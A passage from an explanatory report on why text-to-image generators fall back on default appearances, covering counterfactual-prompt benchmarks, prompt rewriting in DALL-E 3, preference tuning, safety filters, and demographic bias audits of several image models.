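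| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Every model does worse when the prompt contradicts the real world, even if it describes the result. Nano Banana Pro falls from 0.95 to 0.67 under Qwen and from 0.93 to 0.76 under Gemini. All the models do worse still when they have to work out the result themselves. Reasoning before drawing seems to help. BAGEL-CoT, which does this, scores 0.44 under Qwen on counterfactual prompts that describe the result, compared with 0.29 for ordinary BAGEL.

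The scoring probably exaggerates the falls somewhat. If a model scores below 0.5 on the factual version of a scenario, both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario become zero, which affects weaker models most. Qwen's instructions were also to look for flaws in counterfactual pictures but to be "objective and balanced" about factual ones, so part of the fall under Qwen may reflect harsher marking. Gemini had gentler instructions, and its scores still fell by a large amount for every model.

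Comparing the judges also weakens one argument for prior lock-in, the idea that a stronger prior makes counterfactual prompts harder to follow. With Qwen as the judge, Qwen-Image scores higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts but lower on explicit counterfactuals, as expected under prior lock-in. With Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2-dev scores higher on both. Under both judges, the four commercial models have the best factual and counterfactual scores.

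### Three tests of what goes wrong

The paper then uses three diagnostic tests on the ten open models to find out why they fail, all scored by Qwen.

The rule test uses abstract symbols instead of realistic scenes, so that drawing is less of an obstacle. It covers 33 rules in their ordinary form and in altered forms, such as gravity that pulls to the left. The pair test drops the rules and uses 113 rare combinations of concepts, each matched with a common one. The renaming test uses the explicit counterfactuals again, but replaces the names of the key objects or attributes in the described result with descriptive phrases, which should weaken the default if names trigger it.

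| Model | Type | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Gain from renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Z-image | Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Diffusion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-Image | Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Unified | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
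| Show-o2 | Unified | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Unified | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | Unified | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| BAGEL-CoT | Unified | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| OmniGen2 | Unified | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

(Unified models handle both text and images in one system.)

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* concludes that the main obstacle is reasoning about altered rules, not combining unusual features. The low scores on altered rules are weak evidence for this, because the models score nearly as low on ordinary rules. Altering a rule lowers the score by 0.05 on average, and doesn't lower Qwen-Image's score at all. Replacing a common pair with a rare one lowers the score by 0.12 on average, and the drop is larger than the one from altering a rule for all ten models.

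So the rule test mostly shows a missing ability, while the pair test shows more of the pattern expected from a default. The comparison is imperfect because the tests use different prompts and scoring instructions, and a model that already fails most ordinary rules has less room to do worse. The pair test is also closer to the blue arm, and the models still do fairly well on its rare pairs, scoring 0.80 to 0.90.

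### Are names the main cause?

In the renaming test, names account for only a small part of the failures. Renaming raised scores for all ten models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. The average gain was about 0.04, while the average gap between factual and explicit counterfactual prompts was about 0.46, so renaming closed less than a tenth of the gap. Even for FLUX.2-dev, which gained the most, it closed less than a quarter.

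The smallest gains may be partly chance. Half of the models gained only 0.01 or 0.02 from renaming. Repeating the main test with five different random starting points typically changed scores on explicit counterfactuals by about as much, from 0.005 to 0.023 depending on the model. Every model gained, which suggests a real effect, but a descriptive phrase may just explain the requested result better, which would be a simpler cause than weaker defaults. Renaming objects in the factual prompts as well would have helped to check this.

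The paper is therefore probably right that the names it replaced are not the main cause of these failures. Learned appearances may still matter, because a description can bring back the same appearance as a name, as it did for the famous characters. The renaming test also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the altered law.

The paper also claims, more boldly, that diffusion models tie defaults to particular words, while unified models tie them to the underlying concepts. If so, rewording a prompt might be enough for a diffusion model, but a unified model would need deeper changes. The evidence is weak. The four diffusion models gained 0.045 on average and the six unified ones 0.032, and the ranges overlap heavily. Show-o2, a unified model, gained 0.06, more than three of the four diffusion models did. The models are few and also differ in size, training data and text encoder,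 so model type is not yet a good basis for choosing a remedy.

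## Can a default come from something other than the training images?

Several stages of a commercial product can also create or strengthen a default, including the rewriting of prompts. When researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "A dairy farm", all the pictures showed cows on pasture, largely because a language model had added the pasture to the prompt. Without the additions, 60% of the pictures showed cows indoors. Tuning the model on people's preferences and applying safety rules can also create or strengthen defaults. Any of these stages may contribute to a house style, the look that a product's pictures share whatever their subject.

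### A prompt the user never wrote

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that GPT-4 wrote DALL-E 3's prompts in ChatGPT. OpenAI set it up to expand vague requests by "filling in interesting details". GPT-4 also applied content rules and added demographic diversity to descriptions of people. OpenAI warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning.

If $u$ is the user's request, $r$ a rewritten prompt and $d$ the default, then

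$$P(d\mid u)=\sum_r P(r\mid u)\,P(d\mid r).$$

The first factor depends on the language model and the second on the image model. An all-gold C-3PO could therefore appear because the language model wrote "a golden robot", or because it left out the colour and the image model filled in gold.

Rewriting can also make a specific picture harder to get. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned 1,891 people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, and gave each person ten tries to reproduce a target image. Rewriting removed nearly 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, according to The Decoder. This shows that the added details often didn't help, but not that defaults replaced the details people wanted.

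### Cows on pasture

The farm result comes from Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*. They wrote 24 requests for images of dairy and pig farms and sent each one with and without an instruction not to add detail. Most of the requests named a country. OpenAI suggests this instruction to developers who want to limit prompt rewriting.

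They made 100 pictures for each of the 48 resulting prompts, or 4,800 in total. GPT-4o sorted the pictures into outdoor, indoor and unclear, and Sheng checked them all and corrected 4.8%. These are the results for requests that didn't name a country:

| Request | Normal rewriting | With the instruction not to add detail |
|---|---|---|
| A dairy farm | 100% on pasture | 60% indoors |
| A typical dairy farm | 100% on pasture | 56% indoors |
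| The reality of what most dairy farms look like | 94% on pasture | 77% on pasture (rewriting continued) |
| A pig farm | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| A typical pig farm | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
| The reality of what most pig farms look like | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors (rewriting continued) |

Most farm animals in industrialised countries live indoors, and the first two dairy rows show that DALL-E 3 could draw them there. With the same image model and the same request, pictures of indoor farms became common once GPT-4 stopped adding phrases such as "lush, green grass".

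Asking for reality didn't help much, because GPT-4 rewrote that request too. *guest speaker sky sheng*, a post about a talk by Sheng, gives an example in which GPT-4 changed the request to a "typical dairy farm landscape" with cows on green grass and a red barn. The rewrite restored the default that the user had tried to override.

For "A dairy farm in the United States", at least 90% of the pictures showed pasture with normal rewriting, but only 4% did with rewriting blocked, which is close to the real figure of under 3%. The study also reports 94% for a request to show the reality of most dairy farms, but that request named no country, so the 94% and the 4% are not directly comparable.

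The image model also had its own default. With rewriting blocked, only 29% of pictures for "A dairy farm in New Zealand" showed pasture, although 99% of dairy cows there have access to it. Rewritten prompts produced more accurate pictures of New Zealand. So rewriting kept DALL-E 3 from showing a common kind of farm that it could draw, but blocking the rewriting did not always make the pictures accurate.

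Sheng and colleagues call the pastoral scenes disinformation, which they define as deliberate, but their evidence doesn't establish intent. OpenAI hasn't published its full rewriting rules. GPT-4 may have added pasture because much of its training text describes farms as pastoral. The default would then still come from training data, but from text instead of pictures.

The results may not apply to ChatGPT today. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* points out that OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator. The team also used OpenAI's developer interface, not ChatGPT itself. They published their code and data, so repeating the test on a newer model should be fairly easy.

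### Librarians in blazers

With farms, the language model added the unwanted detail. It can also leave a detail unspecified, and the image model then fills it in with a default. Spennemann (2025) found this with librarians and museum curators in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?*. He asked ChatGPT-4o for a picture of a typical member of each profession at work and compared the prompts it wrote with DALL-E's pictures.

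Spennemann's table covers 680 pictures, 493 of them of men, although about 70% of people in these jobs in English-speaking countries are women. ChatGPT's prompts gave no clue to gender for 412 pictures, and DALL-E drew a man in 308 (75%) of these. (The article's text gives 84.9%, which doesn't match the table.) Those 308 make up 62% of all the men, while only 37 men came from prompts that specified a man. This supports his conclusion that most of the skew arose in DALL-E when ChatGPT left a feature open.

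ChatGPT's choice of words probably contributed too. When a blazer was the only possible clue to the person's gender, DALL-E drew a man in 99 of 104 pictures. ChatGPT doesn't use the word only for men, since "blazer" also appeared in 28.5% of its prompts for a separate set of 200 pictures of women. An ordinary detail added by the language model can apparently trigger a default in the image model. Part of the difference may have another cause, such as the kinds of museum for which ChatGPT mentioned blazers.

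ChatGPT and DALL-E had different defaults for age. ChatGPT usually wrote "middle-aged" when it specified an age, but DALL-E drew 59% of the people as young when ChatGPT didn't specify one.

DALL-E also sometimes failed to depict what ChatGPT had specified. In *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (2025), Spennemann checked 710 details in ChatGPT's prompts and found that DALL-E got 15.6% wrong. Errors were rare for glasses but much more common for age. When the prompt didn't mention an age, 170 of 172 curators looked under 30, compared with 19 of 58 when it said "middle-aged". ChatGPT estimated these ages and put 98 of the 172 curators under 20, so its estimates were probably too low. Even so, the comparison suggests that specifying "middle-aged" usually overrode the young default, but not always.

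### Women, birds and a house style

Midjourney can produce nearly the same "default image" for unrelated prompts that contain unfamiliar words. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* studied this using invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, abbreviations, Finnish words and "glitch tokens", which are strings known to cause odd behaviour in language models. The researchers searched a database of training images to exclude words that matched many pictures. They then made 440 pictures with Midjourney 6.1, grouped them by eye and found ten recurring images, including one they named "Lady-Birdhead".

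Every picture started from the same random noise, which probably explains much of the similarity. If the prompt contributes almost nothing and the noise is identical, the pictures should be nearly identical. Changing the noise changed the images, although women and birds kept appearing. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave the same default images, while older versions gave more surreal ones. When the unknown words were part of a longer prompt with familiar words, the default images disappeared.

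The recurring women, birds and painterly look suggest a house style. The researchers had set Midjourney's "stylize" control to zero, so the control can't explain the style. It could still come from the training pictures or from later tuning, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The researchers also asked 30 people to rate from 1 to 7 how satisfied they would be with each of four pictures, given the prompt. A default image scored 2.6 and a picture that matched its prompt scored 4.5, but there was only one picture of each kind, so people may just have disliked that default image. A picture made with "raven" replaced by a nonsense word scored 5.2, higher than the picture that matched its prompt, perhaps because it still looked as if a raven could be there.

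Artists describe a house style in DALL-E 3 as well. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), one artist tried to recreate in DALL-E 3 glitch art made with Midjourney and found the results "just so clean". Another asked for pots with "no pattern and nothing repeats" and still got repeating patterns. But the second case may be a failure to handle negation, and neither case shows which stage was responsible.

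### What tuning on preferences does to variety

Developers often tune an image model to make pictures that people prefer. They typically collect people's choices between pictures, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the image model so that its pictures score higher. If the reward model gives a particular look higher scores, tuning can make that look more common.

Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, give a formula for a related method, which favours high-scoring pictures during generation:

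$$p_\lambda(x\mid c)\propto p_\theta(x\mid c)\,e^{\lambda r(x,c)}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the original model's distribution over pictures $x$ for prompt $c$, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the reward. Some forms of tuning have the same ideal target. Suppose all-gold pictures of C-3PO outnumber red-armed ones by 99 to 1 and each scores one point higher. With $\lambda=2$, the odds rise to about 732 to 1, so a modest difference in reward makes the already rare red-armed version about seven times rarer.

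The best measurements of tuning itself come from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They compared FLUX.1-dev with versions tuned in four ways, using 3,200 prompts that explicitly requested different faces, styles, layouts or lighting and colour. Low variety on this test therefore means that a model failed to follow instructions, not just that it filled gaps in the same way each time. The last column comes from a separate test, GenEval, which checks things such as whether the requested objects appear:

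| Version | Faces (lower is more varied) | Styles | Layouts | Lighting and colour | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| Tuned with D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

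Flow-GRPO cut the range of styles by three quarters, and DanceGRPO cut it by about a quarter. Both trained models drew nearly identical faces when the prompts called for different ones, and in some examples they kept their usual look when the prompt asked for black and white.

The reward model seems to be part of the problem. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism, but the reward model gave a high score to a glossy, overworked picture that a person scored low.

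Tuning can also make the output more varied. SRPO increased variety on three of the four measures, and D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, increased it on all four. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt made Flow-GRPO's pictures more varied on every measure. It did the same for DanceGRPO, except on style, where variety fell further. These results all come from one image model, FLUX.1-dev, and the team designed both the test and the method that did best on it. FLUX.1-dev is also a finished release that its developer may already have tuned, so tuning a raw model could have a different effect.

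*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also treats the loss of variety as a known risk, which it calls "diversity collapse" and attributes to optimizing too heavily for a reward. But low variety alone doesn't prove that a model was preference-tuned. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] each produce very similar pictures when run repeatedly on the same prompt. Both models need only a few steps per picture, and the training that makes them this fast may also reduce variety.

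### Safety rules

Safety rules can remove the detail a user cares about. OpenAI's rewriting step took out the names of public figures and replaced branded objects with generic ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a prompt about the politician Hannah Neumann that became one about "a blonde female politician", so the image model had to draw a generic politician. A similar rule could turn C-3PO into "a golden humanoid robot", which specifies the default colour.

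Other rules apply after the model has generated an image. If a classifier flagged a DALL-E 3 image as too sexual, the system ran the prompt again and steered the new image away from such content. The user saw only the second image, which might look more conventional than the first.

Filters on the training data can change a default too. OpenAI found that its filters for sexual content disproportionately removed pictures of women. For DALL-E 3, it relaxed the broad filters, partly to make the model less biased against drawing women.

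Safety rules might also be part of why ChatGPT draws pastures, since it has refused to draw some common farming practices. Sheng and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it without access to OpenAI's rules.

### How to find the stage responsible

A tester should start by reading the prompt that reached the image model. AlgorithmWatch found that developers could see DALL-E's rewritten prompts but ordinary users couldn't, although Spennemann later retrieved them from ChatGPT's image panel. Suppose someone asks for C-3PO with a blue left arm and gets a gold one. If the rewritten prompt doesn't mention blue, the rewriting caused the error. If it does, the problem arose after the rewriting.

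The language model may rewrite the prompt differently each time, so the tester should save perhaps 100 rewritten prompts with their pictures, and count how often the default appears in the prompts and in the pictures. These counts give estimates of both factors in the formula for rewriting.

The next step is to switch rewriting off and repeat the test. Developers can do this with an open model, but asking a commercial system to leave the prompt alone doesn't always work. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL-E still revised a prompt that asked for no changes, as happened with Sheng's requests for reality. The tester therefore has to check that the prompt stayed the same. If it changed, the tester can send both the original and the rewritten prompt to an open image model. A default that appears only with the rewritten prompt probably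 comes from the rewritten wording.

To test whether tuning affects a default, a tester needs to run the same model before and after tuning, with identical prompts, starting noise and guidance. If the untuned version draws the blue arm much more often, tuning has strengthened the default. If both versions nearly always draw gold, the default was probably there already. Companies rarely release both versions of a commercial model, so outsiders can usually make this comparison only with open models.

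The effect of safety rules is harder to isolate. If a generator draws the requested blue arm on an unfamiliar robot but not on C-3PO, the cause could be a rule about protected characters or the model's much stronger default for C-3PO. Checking whether the rewritten prompt still included his name can help distinguish the two. But ChatGPT's newer image generation is built into the model itself, so there may be no separate prompt to inspect.

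## How does this differ from the unfair portrayal of social groups?

An image generator that draws C-3PO with two gold arms when the prompt asked for a blue one has failed to follow an instruction. Representational bias, a skewed or stereotyped portrayal of social groups, usually appears when the prompt doesn't specify the trait in question. For example, a user might ask for "a doctor" ten times and get ten men. Each picture matches the prompt, so the bias is visible only across the whole set.

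| | C-3PO with a blue left arm | "A doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the prompt | Specifies the feature | Leaves gender, race and age open |
| Correct result | A blue left arm | Disputed |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the user, who doesn't get the picture | Mainly members of the group, whether or not they use the generator |
| Measure of success | Each picture matches the prompt | The mix across many pictures matches a chosen target |

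If the prompt contains only C-3PO's name, an all-gold droid is a fair answer. "A doctor" has no such agreed answer.

A model can pass a test of instruction following and fail a fairness audit, or the reverse. Suppose a generator draws a female doctor whenever the prompt asks for one and a male doctor otherwise. It follows instructions but fails the audit. Another generator might draw a woman half the time, whatever the prompt asks for. It would pass the audit but get half the requests for a female doctor wrong.

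Current models show something of this split. Dai and colleagues gave four generators the neutral prompts from their stereotype benchmark. The benchmark keeps only scenes in which another model, Qwen-Image, leaned towards the stereotype, so high stereotype scores are expected. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, the highest share of the four, but it also had the highest stereotype score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 matched only 78% and scored 3.22. Following prompts better clearly didn't make GPT Image 2 less stereotyped.

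### The right mix of people

Whether a mix of people is fair depends on the population it is compared with. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares faces from eight models with the world's population, which it counts as about 11% white. In three of the models, more than 80% of the faces were white. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used the US workforce instead. Their software classed 99% of Stable Diffusion's software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones. A model that drew 56% of software developers as white would match that workforce but still show about five times the world's share of white people.

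A local standard is also possible. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) points out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need different mixes of people. Counting pictures can't settle which standard is right. Someone illustrating an article about today's software industry may want to reflect the actual workforce, while someone designing a school careers poster may want a more even mix.

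Some defaults are lopsided by almost any standard. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the versions of Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026. Balestri ran each of four prompts 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 pictures. Software classed 96.4% of the people in them as white (95.9% for Nano Banana and 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5). It found no Black or Asian people in Nano Banana's 1,600 pictures.

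The two models had opposite defaults for gender, and in one of them the default depended heavily on the wording:

| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An audit that used only "someone" would conclude that GPT Image 1.5 mostly draws women.

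The figure for race is less certain than it looks. Balestri also measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Nano Banana's images of "a person" averaged 5.1, near the middle, although the software classed at least 335 of those 400 people as white. Balestri suggests that make-up and warm lighting darkened the women's measured skin. The software may also have labelled too many ambiguous faces white.

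Dai and colleagues note that Luccioni and colleagues were among those who ran audits like this in 2023, measuring defaults with prompts such as "a photo of a [profession]".

Even a model that shows groups in the right proportions can draw one group with less variety than another. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that in three models, pictures classed as showing Black people resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew a diverse range of skin tones, yet its pictures were the most alike overall. This lack of variety is closer to the C-3PO problem, since the model seems to have a narrow prototype for the group.

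### Does a model exaggerate its training data?

A model might reproduce the skews in its training data or make them worse, which researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this for gender in 62 occupations. They made 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion for each occupation and each of four prompts, then compared them with training pictures whose captions mention the occupation. Their measure is

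$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|,$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive value means that the generated pictures are further from an even split.

In their example of engineers, 25% of the training pictures show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, so $A$ is 40 − 25 = 15 points, and the model seems to amplify the skew considerably. But many training captions state the person's gender, and the test prompts don't. Among training pictures whose captions leave it out, only 10% show women, so $A$ is zero when the generated pictures are compared with those.

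The difference arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the training captions and the prompts more alike in several ways, and most of the apparent amplification went away:

| Comparison | Average amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
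| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

So the model mostly reproduced the skew that came with each kind of caption. The last row is the most favourable test possible, since few users write prompts that match a training caption. The 4.35 points in the row above remain partly unexplained. The averages leave out occupations in which the training data and the generated pictures leaned in opposite directions. The study covers only gender, in two old versions of one model.

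The same effect could strengthen C-3PO's default. If fans mention his red arm in most captions of pictures that show it, the pictures captioned with only his name will be even more uniformly gold than his pictures as a whole. Anyone who compares how often the red arm appears in all his training pictures with how often it appears in images generated from his name alone could mistake this for amplification.

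### When an explicit request about a person fails

Image generators often follow explicit requests about people. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with training captions that state a gender, it drew that gender 98% of the time. These prompts were easy, though, because the model had trained on such captions. Requests that contradict a stereotype are harder, and in these cases unfair portrayal overlaps with the C-3PO problem.

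Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", and most of the people it drew had darker skin, sometimes with features such as blue eyes. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut or a broken-down building. DALL-E drew "a disabled woman leading a meeting" as a woman listening to someone else, but it did show a blonde woman leading one. The researchers conclude that Stable Diffusion can't separate poverty from Blackness whatever the prompt. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they show striking examples but don't report how often each request succeeded.

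Dai and colleagues did measure success, and found that Qwen-Image followed 72% of requests that agreed with a stereotype and 48% of those that contradicted one across their whole benchmark. The prompt "A woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every picture they made.

Stronger defaults unexpectedly made the stereotype easier to get without making requests against it less successful. Those requests succeeded about 53% of the time in scenes where only some of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype, and did no worse where all of them did. The success rate of requests for the stereotype rose from 81% to 97%, which widened the gap between the two. The kind of failure also changed. With the strongest defaults, 31% of the pictures that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it instead, compared with 3% where there was no default.

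The best-known failed requests about identity involved two people. In April 2024, Mia Sato of The Verge tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator to draw an Asian man with a white woman. According to VentureBeat, she got only one accurate picture of a mixed couple, which showed an Asian woman with a much older white man. Engadget's *Meta’s AI image generator struggles to create images of couples* reports the same failure in its own test. Thorbecke, in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, describes further tests at CNN:

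- An Asian man with a white wife, or an Asian woman with a white husband, came out as an Asian couple.
- A Black woman with a white husband came out as a Black couple.
- An Asian woman with a Caucasian friend came out as two Asian women.
- A Black woman with an Asian friend came out as two Black women.

A default of drawing white people can't explain these results, because in all five requests both people came out with the race of the person named first. The model may have learned from its training pictures that couples and friends usually look alike. It may also have mixed up the two descriptions, which would be a binding failure like the green on Davis's bicycle. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) attributes failures with several people mainly to "semantic leakage", in which one person's features blend into another's while the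 picture forms.

These explanations would be fairly easy to test. If a request for a man in a red shirt and a woman in a blue one also produces two red shirts, the generator has trouble keeping any two people's features apart. If it gets the shirts right but not the couple's races, the problem is more specific to race. Testers should also name the white person first, because none of CNN's five requests did.

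Other generators had similar trouble. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a test with a prompt about a doctor from Ghana and children in a hospital in Oslo. Each generator made 16 pictures, and none showed a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. That prompt only implied skin colour, but several other prompts gave the same result.

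NextShark's *Meta's AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reports that by 10 April 2024, Meta's generator could sometimes draw an Asian man with a white woman. No one seems to have published a retest of these requests on the generators of 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, Dai and colleagues showed that recent open models still fail many requests that contradict a stereotype. They compared GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 with the others only on neutral prompts, so their results don't show whether the best commercial models have the same problem.

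### Why adding diversity wouldn't help C-3PO

Developers can make pictures of people more varied by adding words such as "diverse" to the prompt. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", it expanded the request to "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed much variety. DALL-E 3 made no such addition to "a successful person" in the example they give, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

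The equivalent for C-3PO would be to vary his arm colour whenever the prompt doesn't mention it. Some users who wanted the ordinary droid would then get one with a blue arm, and the user who asked for a blue arm might still get a gold one.

Something similar happened with Google's Gemini in February 2024, when users got racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A prompt for German soldiers of the 1940s doesn't mention skin colour, but the historical setting mostly settles it. Gemini treated a detail as open when the user had effectively specified it. (Raghavan, a Google executive,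 doesn't explain how the tuning worked.)

Meta's generator failed to show a mixed-race couple when people asked for one, but it also added racial variety that nobody had requested. Baum and Villasenor note that it drew criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

Instructions to diversify can also replace one uniform result with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral and diversity prompts for five occupations on five models. With the diversity prompt, Grok-2's chief executives went from all men to all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and remained all women. With only ten pictures for each combination, small changes mean little, but these two are too large to be chance.

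Fixing the C-3PO problem would help with fairness more than fixing unfairness would help with the C-3PO problem. If a generator reliably follows instructions, a developer can choose an identity for each picture in advance and produce any mix. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes a system that works this way. With a target of 90% women in 50 pictures, it produced 45 women and 5 men. But the method failed where the generator didn't follow instructions. DALL-E 3 couldn't produce the four palest shades on the Monk scale, even when the target leaned heavily towards light skin.

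Suppose a developer uses Qwen-Image for scenes with the strongest defaults, and requests the stereotype in half of the pictures and its opposite in the other half. By a rough estimate from Dai and colleagues' figures, about 64% of the pictures would show the stereotype and only 27% or 28% would show the opposite.

Even if a generator followed every prompt perfectly, the developer would still have to decide which mix of people to ask for, and when, whereas a user who asks for a blue arm has already identified the feature that matters. Dai and colleagues also tried to reduce stereotypes on neutral prompts by rewriting the prompt or adjusting its encoding. The best versions improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the relevant stereotype, but by at most 2.9 when the system had to look it up.

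### One problem or two?

Some researchers treat skewed pictures of people and objects as a single problem. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for household objects without naming a place, and 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens it produced looked more like its North American versions than its Asian or African ones. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) extends this comparison to 8,000 pictures of everyday objects from five models. Objects from neutral prompts looked most like those from prompts mentioning middle-aged or white people, and least like those from prompts mentioning elderly people or women. On this view, the gold droid, the American door and the male doctor are all products of skewed data. Creative Bloq similarly blames training data for Meta's failure with couples.

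Others keep fairness separate because it concerns people. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* reserves "representation bias" for demographic groups. The main argument for the separation is the harm that unfair portrayals can do. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research that links repeated exposure to stereotyped images with discrimination and hostility, although they didn't measure how generated pictures affect viewers. In *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024), the OECD's incident monitor classes the Meta case as harm to communities and a violation of rights, neither of which would apply to a gold arm.

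Each view is right for a different kind of prompt. If a user asks for a female mover and gets a man, or asks for C-3PO with a blue arm and gets a gold one, the generator has failed to follow an explicit instruction. The first failure is worse because of what it implies about women, but the technical fault is the same. When the prompt leaves the feature open, the shared causes matter less. Developers can leave C-3PO gold without wronging anyone, but for doctors they have to choose what mix of people to show, and keeping the default counts as choosing one.

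## What can steer an image away from the default while it is being made?

The best-supported way to change the colour of something with a strong default is to generate the ordinary version first and then edit it. When researchers edited pictures to give animals colours they don't naturally have, about nine in ten edits passed inspection. Other methods act earlier, through the wording of the prompt, an attached picture or the calculation that turns noise into an image. They all leave the trained model unchanged, but several need more access than commercial products give.

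### Names, descriptions and negative prompts

Leaving out a famous name makes sense for someone who wants an original robot, but a description alone can still produce the famous character, as it did for nearly half of the characters that He and colleagues tested. Putting the character's name in the negative prompt cut that number by more than half, and the pictures still matched the general description. The vaguer negative prompt "Copyrighted character" had no effect when the main prompt was the character's name.

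Someone who wants C-3PO himself should keep the name and describe how the changed part looks, such as "a blue left arm". Extra precision may not help, since in the clock study, describing the hands in words worked no better than giving the time in digits.

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in guidance, as *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) explains. The noise estimate at each step becomes

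$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\varepsilon_-+w\,(\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-)=\varepsilon_++(w-1)(\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-),$$

where $\varepsilon_+$ is the estimate with the main prompt, $\varepsilon_-$ is the estimate with the negative prompt and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. The right-hand version, which *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) uses in a slightly different notation, is easier to interpret. The system starts from the estimate for the main prompt and exaggerates whatever distinguishes it from the unwanted picture. At $w=1$ the negative prompt does nothing.

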